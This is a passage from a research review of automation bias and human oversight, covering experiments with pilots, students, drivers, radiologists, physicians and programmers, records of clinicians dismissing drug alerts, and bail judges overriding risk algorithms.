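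Half the students had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid then missed six events and gave a wrong direction for six others.

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The comparison of these omission errors is a clean one because the gauges showed the same thing to both groups. The aided students also made commission errors, following the aid's wrong directions 65 per cent of the time even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong directions.

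Even so, the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses to the 100 events against 84 for the unaided group. Aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked, but about two fewer where it was silent and about four fewer where it gave wrong directions. Whether a company should want such an aid therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a mistake on one of the 12 failure events does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary one, the students did better without the aid.

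Students underestimated the aid, so too much faith in its accuracy cannot explain these errors. It gave correct notice and correct directions 94 per cent of the time, but students put both figures at about 82 per cent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that people can delegate a job to a machine without thinking highly of it. That finding rests on correlations among 39 people, and some may have justified their mistakes to themselves afterwards by saying that the job belonged to the aid. Students with the aid rated the task as hard as those without it did, and they steered no better.

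### Professional pilots

Professional pilots have far more experience of when to distrust an instrument than students with ten minutes' practice, but they too followed a false alarm in simulated flights. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that researchers programmed a warning display, which closely resembled that of a Boeing 747-400, to announce a nonexistent engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although they had been reminded while preparing for the flights that five other indications of an engine fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

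These results cannot be compared with those of unaided pilots, because pilots without the warning system would have no false warning to follow. Aviation Today mentions a separate experiment that comes closer to such a comparison. In it, 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, while 75 per cent of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically did so.

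Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight data on computer screens, in scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other information and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, and conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The comparison therefore gives employers little reason to think that telling people they are accountable will produce the same behaviour.

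Pilots also tended to remember seeing evidence that had not been there. A pilot who expects a high temperature reading with a fire warning may sincerely report having seen that reading. The same problem is likely when a reviewer is asked what she checked before approving a wrong output, so the interviewer should also look for independent records of what she opened.

### Two people watching the same aid

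Under the four-eyes principle, a second person should catch much of what the first one misses. Skitka and colleagues tested this in a study published in 2000, using the same simulation to compare 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the displays and worked through a list of 75 multiplication problems, meant to imitate a co-pilot's other duties.

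Skitka reports that pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error. Across the experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not flag, or 31 per cent, and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directions. If the two members of a pair had missed events independently, together they would have missed about 10 per cent. The experiment was easily large enough to detect a drop of that size, though it might not have detected a slight benefit.

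An experiment with pairs of students at one screen is weak evidence about two bank employees who each examine a payment separately. The student co-pilot had arithmetic to do, both students saw the same aid, and each may have relied on the other. Psychologists call this reliance social loafing, and Skitka cites earlier research in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes as people working alone. Professional pilots in crews of two showed automation bias in a parallel simulation, but no pilots flew alone for comparison.

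The experimenters also varied the training. Students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.6 wrong directions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. They still missed as many events as everyone else when the aid was silent, probably because they had no direction to prompt a check at that moment. Telling students that they must verify the aid's directions, or adding the word "Verify" to each one, had no detectable effect.

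### How much the machine does

These systems differ in how much of the job they take over. Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to see whether that matters. They divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A lending system might collect an applicant's bank records, estimate the risk of default, recommend a refusal and send the letter. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more within a stage or also takes over later stages.

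For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely that order matched the order of people's results. Tau is 1 if results always improve with more automation and −1 if they always get worse. For performance on the main task, tau averaged 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to take over by hand. Human factors researchers compare this pattern to felling trees, because taller trees fall harder. Situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what the system is doing and what will happen next, also declined with more automation, with an average tau of −0.29. Workload tended to fall too, though less clearly.

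The harm seemed most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Human reviewers are in that situation when they approve or reject a decision the system has already proposed. A lender might preserve more of its staff's judgement by showing them a risk estimate and letting them decide than by showing them a recommended refusal.

The result for breakdowns is less certain than the one for routine work. It comes from nine of the 18 experiments, and their results were inconsistent. Because tau uses only rank order, it cannot show whether the loss at failure is large or trivial. The breakdowns were also complete, so the person knew that the machine had stopped or at least had to do the whole task. By contrast, a reviewer usually faces a system that is still running and has produced one wrong answer among hundreds of right ones.

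How long a task has been automated may also matter. In a separate 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three flight tasks for ten minutes at a time and found no lasting loss in performance when people resumed doing it manually. Each group had only six people, but the result fits Bainbridge's account, in which skill fades over months or years of monitoring.

Jamieson and Skraaning object to using such experiments to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, with behaviour that emerges from many interacting parts, so designers should develop principles by observing complex systems. If they are right, combining more laboratory studies will not help much, because each has the same limitation.

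### Rare targets

The monitoring experiments do not separate the effect of the machine from the effect of failures being rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested the effect of rarity in a task with no automation. Volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images made to resemble X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that false alarms became less common as misses rose, which suggests that people required stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare.

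Volunteers may not care much about finding a picture of a hammer, so in 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested specialists in a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent. The images were identical and the readers were experts doing their own job, so poor training and low stakes don't explain the difference. On this evidence, a test in which errors are common will overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in ordinary work.

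### Drivers who saw the obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports that drivers can see and recognise a hazard yet still fail to avoid it. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation would not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

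The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let the car crash, but it doesn't mention where they were looking. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Those who crashed did so because they expected the car to deal with the object in its path.

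A camera that tracks drivers' eyes would have recorded these people as attentive. An office could make the same mistake if it judged a reviewer's attention by how long she keeps a document open. She may notice something odd and still approve the output because she assumes the system has accounted for it.

The drivers' expectation was reasonable given their experience. On another test track, researchers gave 36 people a car that would brake or steer around a box by itself. Most glanced at the box and let the car avoid it, which was safe. From the driver's seat, the two situations look much alike until it is nearly too late to act.

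Findings about how drivers behave before any emergency are less consistent. In their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the earlier literature as mixed. In some studies, people looked away from the road much more often with the automation on. Some found poorer levels of mental workload than in manual driving, while others found similar levels.

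### From the laboratory to ordinary work

Most of the participants met failures far more often than a working reviewer would. The table puts the rates side by side.

| Experiment | Participants | How often something went wrong | Share missed or wrongly followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock | Servicemen | 24 times an hour | 16%, rising above 25% |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, constant reliability | Adults aged 19 to 43 | 12 or 42 times an hour | About two-thirds |
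| Skitka, working alone with an aid | Students | About 11 times an hour | 41% of silences, 65% of wrong directions |
| Wolfe and colleagues, rarest targets | Volunteers | 1 image in 100 | 30% |
| *Automation Expectation Mismatch* | Drivers | Once, after 30 minutes | 28% |

A checker who releases 40 payments a day from a system that makes one error per thousand payments will see an error about every 25 working days. To study ten such errors per person, each participant would have to review 10,000 payments. Researchers raise the failure rate because they have no other practical way to collect enough data.

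Frequent failures in an experiment probably make people look more vigilant than they would be at work, since anyone who has just caught a failure expects another. Low stakes have the opposite effect. Skitka's students were earning course credit, and no aircraft would crash if they ignored a gauge. They also had no colleagues to consult, no years of experience with the system and no way to ask for more time. Nobody knows how far these influences cancel out, so it would be a mistake to take 41 or 65 per cent as the miss rate for a bank or a hospital.

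The differences between groups are more reliable than the miss rates. Skitka's students had the same stakes, practice and gauges whether or not they had the automated aid, but only those with the aid missed many of the events. Pilots and air-traffic controllers also missed automation failures, and radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare, so these effects are hard to dismiss as student carelessness.

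## Experiments on accepting and correcting machine advice

In most monitoring experiments, people had to notice a failure while they were busy with something else. Someone who approves payments or loans instead gets a finished answer from the system and must accept or correct it. She can fail by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). In signal detection terms, over-reliance lowers her hit rate and under-reliance raises her false-alarm rate. An experiment that counts only one kind of failure cannot show whether her review makes the results better or worse.

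Experimenters usually write the machine's advice themselves, or alter it, so that they know where the errors are.

### What a reviewer needs to know

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a value for one year and one category of emissions, "according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these values themselves, imitating mistakes that language models made in an earlier study of such tables.

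The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value. Workers judged about two-thirds of the seven correctly, which is not much better than the 57 per cent they would have scored by marking every value as wrong.

The workers' success at catching errors depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82 per cent of garbled figures, such as a number with two digits confused, and about 77 per cent of values taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to apply the rules for a valid figure, although those rules appeared on every screen. Lack of knowledge also made them reject correct advice. Only 21 per cent accepted a correct value from a table in a BlackBerry report, which they could recognise as correct only if they knew about two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity.

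In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. They flagged fewer errors than the other half, but they also wrongly flagged fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent without the extra step, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. The typing seems to have made workers more reluctant to flag values without making them better at telling right from wrong ones. A bank that makes staff justify in writing each rejection of a proposed loan should expect the same result, with fewer rejections of both bad and good proposals. If the bank is most worried about missed errors, it should put the extra work elsewhere. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct the ones they flag.

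Workers did about equally well whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong, and offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers did not clearly improve their work. Ten tables may be too few for trust to build up, and a bonus cannot help workers apply rules they don't understand.

About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The sceptics were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong values, and attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The sceptics also rejected more correct values, but this lowered their accuracy only slightly in this experiment because most of the values were wrong. The finding is therefore weak evidence for choosing sceptics to review a system that is rarely wrong.

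### Checks that could not expose the error

A reviewer can check carefully and still never test the part that is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks each with a coding agent, a program that writes and edits code on request. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect, an error that the checks didn't catch, in the other two. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions. They resolved 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome.

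In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal it, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks. In 23 of these they took only generic steps, such as repeating an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26, and they fixed two more defects by other routes. Most misses therefore happened because people chose checks that the faulty code would pass, which left them with no evidence to interpret.

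The participants did not know when they had missed a defect. After 34 of the 43 misses (79 per cent), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, and on average they were almost as confident about defective code as about code they had repaired. Asking reviewers on a form whether they are confident in their approval would therefore add little. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, about 0.9 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

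Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairs. In the emissions experiment, workers spent an average of 55 seconds on values whether they judged them correctly or not. The time stamps that Laux and Ruschemeier suggest as evidence in court are therefore an unreliable guide to how good a check was.

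Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, which is too few to conclude that a single success makes people careless again. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with resolution rates from 8 to 75 per cent, although the difference remained after adjusting for this. The 9 per cent is also doubtful because participants resolved about 39 per cent of silent defects that came before the visible failure. If their extra care had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

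Participants resolved 28 per cent of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51 per cent in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They chose better tests and interpreted them better, but did not check more often. Everyone received this feedback, so its effect cannot be separated from that of practice. Programming skill probably helped too, since beginners resolved 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

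### Does the source of the advice matter?

These experiments leave open whether people accept wrong advice because it comes from a machine. The economists Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this in 2021 with 292 students at the Swiss university ETH, as described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students used short profiles of other people to predict how well they had done in a maths test, and could take an estimate from a simple statistical model or from a person. The researchers had picked human estimates that closely matched the model's, and told the students that the two sources were equally accurate.

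When students had to use an estimate unchanged, 66 per cent preferred the model's. Letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the estimates less accurate.

Students adjusted the model's estimates less often than the human ones, which is fairly direct evidence that they deferred to the machine because it was a machine. The effect on accuracy was less clear. Predictions based on the model's advice were slightly worse than those based on human advice, but the difference could be due to chance. Whatever the source, students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and they changed them by less. They may have been unable to do better, even though this looks like a serious failure of review. For example, if someone with an excellent school record had a bad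 day and failed the test, both the model and a sensible student would predict a high score from the profile.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had already taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They could choose to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, as well as ordinary reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

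Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 85 per cent and those with flawed advice 73 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnoses were right in 90.5 and 76.1 per cent of cases, respectively. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, physicians with wrong advice still got the diagnosis right in about 62 per cent of those cases, almost 29 percentage points below the rate for physicians with unaltered advice.

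Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information has this effect. A misleading referral letter, for instance, might have caused just as many of these physicians to make mistakes. The trial cannot rule this out because no group received the same errors from a human source. Every group received advice and took the course, so the trial also does not show whether flawed recommendations were worse than none or whether the training helped.

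How a hospital should respond depends on whether physicians defer to AI in particular or to any plausible suggestion. If any plausible suggestion sways them, teaching them about the failings of AI addresses only part of the problem, and letting them examine the case before they see anyone's suggestion would be more useful. Sele and Chugunova's results partly support both explanations, since students deferred more to the model but also left large human errors uncorrected.

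### Doctors who could see the results

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would correct a bad system if they could see what happened to their patients. They ran two online experiments, with 105 and 118 people who said they worked as doctors. Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

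In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whichever label they had. The doctors nevertheless gave it to 89 per cent of patients with the high-sensitivity label and only 56 per cent of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their ratings averaged 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest.

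Following the labels made them look correct. At those treatment rates, about 65 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48 per cent of the others, only because the others got the drug less often. To discover the mistake, a doctor had to compare the recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups. Lenders have a similar problem when they refuse everyone a system scores low, because they never find out which of those people would have repaid.

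In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors gave it to 78 per cent of patients labelled high-sensitivity and 37 per cent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was zero. A doctor who treated 78 per cent of the high-sensitivity group saw most of the treated patients recover and had only about seven untreated patients to compare them with.

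Unlike Beck's online workers, these doctors behaved much the same whatever they thought of AI, though Vinas and colleagues measured attitudes only in the first experiment. In an earlier version with members of the public, the researchers did not describe the labels as coming from an AI, and the labels misled people in the same way. This fits the argument of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, because a label can evidently mislead without a machine's authority.

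It was reasonable for the doctors to follow the labels at first, because they knew nothing else about the patients. Vinas and colleagues also point out that most physicians learn to work within tested classifications and not to challenge them without a strong reason. The doctors' mistake was not changing their minds after seeing 60 results. In a real clinic, they would have medical histories and colleagues' opinions to weigh against the label, but they would rarely see the result of each decision within seconds.

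### An aid that gets worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked whether hearing heart sounds for themselves would help physicians notice that a diagnostic aid had begun to fail. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

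Participants read that the aid had been 96 per cent accurate when its developers tested it. In fact, the researchers had set its recommendations by hand, making them right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they showed a picture of the sound wave from a different recording than the one played, as a further clue that something was wrong.

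Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last, where chance would have produced 50 per cent. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants overrode 58 per cent of them. When the researchers later asked about the experience, 12.5 per cent of participants mentioned that the aid had become less reliable, and only 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly about changes in the system.

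Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes reviewers think for themselves. Their unaided accuracy did not decline over the four blocks, so the recordings had not become harder. From the second block on, their unaided answers were more accurate than their aided ones. Answering first did not protect people from the bad advice. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that this group would do better, but in the last block it got 52 per cent right after seeing the recommendation, while the group that saw the recommendation first got 65 per cent.

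One possible reason is that participants blamed themselves. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell sooner than their trust in the aid, although those answers were as good as before. The researchers offer this explanation tentatively. Deferring to the aid in any single case would also have been sensible, given what participants had read. If a physician is right 80 per cent of the time, the aid is right 96 per cent, and their mistakes are independent, then the aid is right in about 86 per cent of the cases where they disagree.

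The physician could still have discovered the fault by counting disagreements. Under the same assumptions, she would disagree on about 22 per cent of recordings with a working aid, but on 80 per cent with one that is always wrong. Nobody can see this pattern in one case, and a busy physician may not keep a count. The hospital's software could easily keep one if physicians recorded their own answers before seeing the aid's, which is a reason to have them do so even where it does not improve individual decisions. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than physicians to detect malfunctions across many patients.

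### Rejecting correct advice

In the first block of the heart-sounds experiment, participants relied on the aid too little. The aid was right nine times out of ten, so they would have scored 90 per cent by accepting every recommendation, but they scored 81 per cent. They must have rejected at least 9 per cent of the correct recommendations, or about 21 per cent if they also caught every error.

Radiologists made the same kind of mistake in a study by Dratsch and colleagues. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent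 when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

But even when the suggestion was correct, readers at every level of experience gave the wrong rating to nearly one mammogram in five. Inexperienced readers corrected wrong suggestions at about the same rate. The table applies the study's figures to the last 40 mammograms, for which 70 per cent of the suggestions were correct.

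| Readers | Wrong suggestions put right | Correct suggestions rejected | Overall accuracy, against 70% for the suggestions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 46% | 18% | 71% |

On these figures, only the very experienced readers improved on the suggestions, and only slightly. Their advantage came from catching more errors without rejecting more of the correct suggestions, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more resistant to advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, by contrast, describes physicians who often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impression, and raises the possibility that experience makes them more resistant to advice that contradicts their intuition. Both effects are plausible, but in Dratsch's study experience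 helped.

Researchers have paid more attention to over-reliance than to under-reliance. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. They treat over-reliance and under-reliance as forms of badly calibrated trust, meaning trust that does not match what the system can do. Their review cannot show which is more common because they searched for studies of automation bias and over-reliance, and excluded studies of trust calibration that did not address automation bias.

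Developers often add explanations so that reviewers can judge a system's advice. Romeo and Conti found that explanations tended to make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Very technical explanations and very simple ones could both increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. If an explanation makes a reviewer accept more advice, whether right or wrong, it will reduce under-reliance but worsen over-reliance. It improves the reviewer's judgement only if it is less convincing when the advice is wrong.

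### When people improve on the machine

Whether a reviewer adds value depends on what the result is compared with. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person would without help. In the last three blocks of their experiment, participants met the first standard because they were more accurate than the failing aid, but they missed the second because they would have been more accurate without it.

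*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether people and AI together did better than the better of the two alone. On average they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations. People with AI did outperform people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, but adding a person did not usually improve on the AI's performance. Vinas and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as evidence that the combination outperforms both people alone and AI alone, which was not its average result.

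The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the advice is bad. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study fit this explanation. The combination showed losses in tasks that required a decision and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. Human review usually means making a decision, so it is the type of task that showed losses.

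These averages do not show that organisations should remove the reviewer, because accuracy does not measure how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the last block of the heart-sounds experiment, participants got 58 per cent right, while the aid alone would have got everything wrong. The programmers removed 28 of the 71 defects that had passed the automatic checks, all of which would otherwise have gone into use.

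Some of this evidence comes from older technology and may not apply to the systems employers use now. Sele and Chugunova used a simple statistical model that other researchers had published by 2018, and Vaccaro and colleagues included experiments published up to June 2023. ChatGPT-4o, released in 2024, has since had several more capable successors. Beck, Vinas and Schlicker wrote the advice themselves or edited it by hand. Their findings about how people respond to advice do not become outdated when a particular model does, but the errors they planted may be easier or harder to spot than those of a current system.

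As in the monitoring experiments, the errors were also far more common than they would be in a working system.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Source of the advice | How much was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers | Researchers | 4 of 7 scored values |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Programmers | Coding agent with planted defects | 4 of 6 tasks |
| Qazi and colleagues, flawed-advice group | Physicians | ChatGPT-4o with planted errors | 3 of 6 cases |
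| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | Researchers | 12 of 50 mammograms |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Physicians and students | Recommendations edited by researchers | 1 of 10 recordings, rising to 10 of 10 |

The first block of the heart-sounds experiment, with one error in ten recommendations, comes closest to ordinary conditions. Participants in that block did worse than they would have by accepting every recommendation.

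## Records of overrides and approvals in working systems

Hospitals and courts usually know only what their staff did, such as how many warnings doctors dismissed or how many recommendations judges overrode. These records come from ordinary work with real stakes, but they are much harder to interpret than the results of an experiment, where the researchers planted the errors and know where they are.

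### Why an override rate is ambiguous

If a bank's reviewers override 3 per cent of a system's outputs, they may be excellent or useless. In the notation of signal detection theory, the override rate is

r = e·h + (1 − e)·f,

where e is the system's error rate, h the reviewer's hit rate and f her false-alarm rate. The bank observes r and has three unknowns.

Two reviewers can have the same override rate but opposite effects on accuracy. Suppose one system is wrong 3 per cent of the time, and its reviewer corrects every error and overrides no correct outputs. Another system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and its reviewer overrides 3 per cent of outputs at random. Both reviewers override 3 per cent of outputs, but the first removes every error and the second raises the error rate from 10 to 12.4 per cent.

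To tell the two apart, someone has to find out how both the accepted and the overridden cases turned out. Often the decision itself makes that impossible. A court, for instance, never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have turned up for trial. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Leaving out the cases with unknown outcomes doesn't solve it, because a judge probably had some reason to trust the high-risk defendants she released.

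### Dismissed drug alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software compares it with the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose too high for weak kidneys. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the early studies in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of such alerts. The override records lack outcomes, but researchers can have experts reread the patient's chart and decide whether the doctor was right to override the alert.

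In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues studied about 157,000 alerts shown to prescribers during outpatient care. Prescribers dismissed 53 per cent of the alerts, and the researchers judged 53 per cent of those dismissals appropriate. On those figures, prescribers wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts.

Prescribers dismissed 77 per cent of allergy warnings and 78 per cent of warnings about kidney function, but 92 per cent of the allergy dismissals were appropriate, against 12 per cent of the kidney ones. A manager comparing only dismissal rates would have missed this difference. Allergy lists often contain old or mild reactions that the doctor can safely discount, whereas a patient with failing kidneys usually needs a different dose.

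In 2018 Nanji and colleagues reported similar results for hospital inpatients. Prescribers dismissed 73 per cent of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60 per cent of the dismissals the researchers examined were appropriate, but for kidney-related alerts only 2 per cent were.

Adrian Wong and colleagues, also in 2018, looked at what happened to patients after 2,448 dismissals in intensive care. They judged 82 per cent of the dismissals appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate dismissals and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Doctors may make more inappropriate dismissals for patients who are already very ill, which could explain some of the gap, but the gap is still good evidence that the chart reviewers were measuring something that matters to patients.

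The number of alerts seems to be part of the reason clinicians override them. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that primary care clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder about a patient's care with each additional reminder in the same visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of the reminders were repeats. A hospital that adds a worthless alert may therefore make clinicians less likely to accept the useful ones.

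These studies provide little evidence about the alerts that doctors obeyed. A doctor who cancels a good prescription because of a bad warning has made a commission error, but that error counts as a success in a tally of dismissals.

### Judges and bail

In much of the United States, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score and a recommendation. The judge can override the recommendation, and that freedom matters legally. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes how the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges kept discretion over how to use them. Neither court could know whether that discretion improved decisions.

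Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how often judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. Their data covered 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended release for about 84 per cent of defendants. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

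The law in that city gives bail judges one aim, which is to release most people while keeping down pretrial misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. A judge's misconduct rate still isn't a fair measure of skill, because a lenient judge releases riskier people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

Δ = (misconduct rate among those the judge released) − (misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share).

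Suppose a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, and 20 per cent of those released commit misconduct. If the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores, and 17 per cent of them had committed misconduct, Δ would be 3 percentage points. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but releases more of them than it recommends, has a Δ of zero however often she overrides it.

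The second rate is hard to estimate because it includes people whom the algorithm would have released but judges detained. The researchers used the way the court assigns cases. Defendants arrested at the same time and place go to whichever judge is on shift, so different judges see much the same mix of people. Among defendants below a given risk score, one judge may release 85 per cent, another 92 and another 98. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges and extended the line to 100 per cent to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that score had been released. They repeated this for a range of scores.

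Without the random element, the same records are almost useless for comparing judges with the algorithm. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of judges made override decisions no better than random ones. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

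The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an override count could not have identified them. The two groups also had similar politics and years of experience, although far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to be that the better judges used facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges became more likely to detain people with low scores, and misconduct did not fall.

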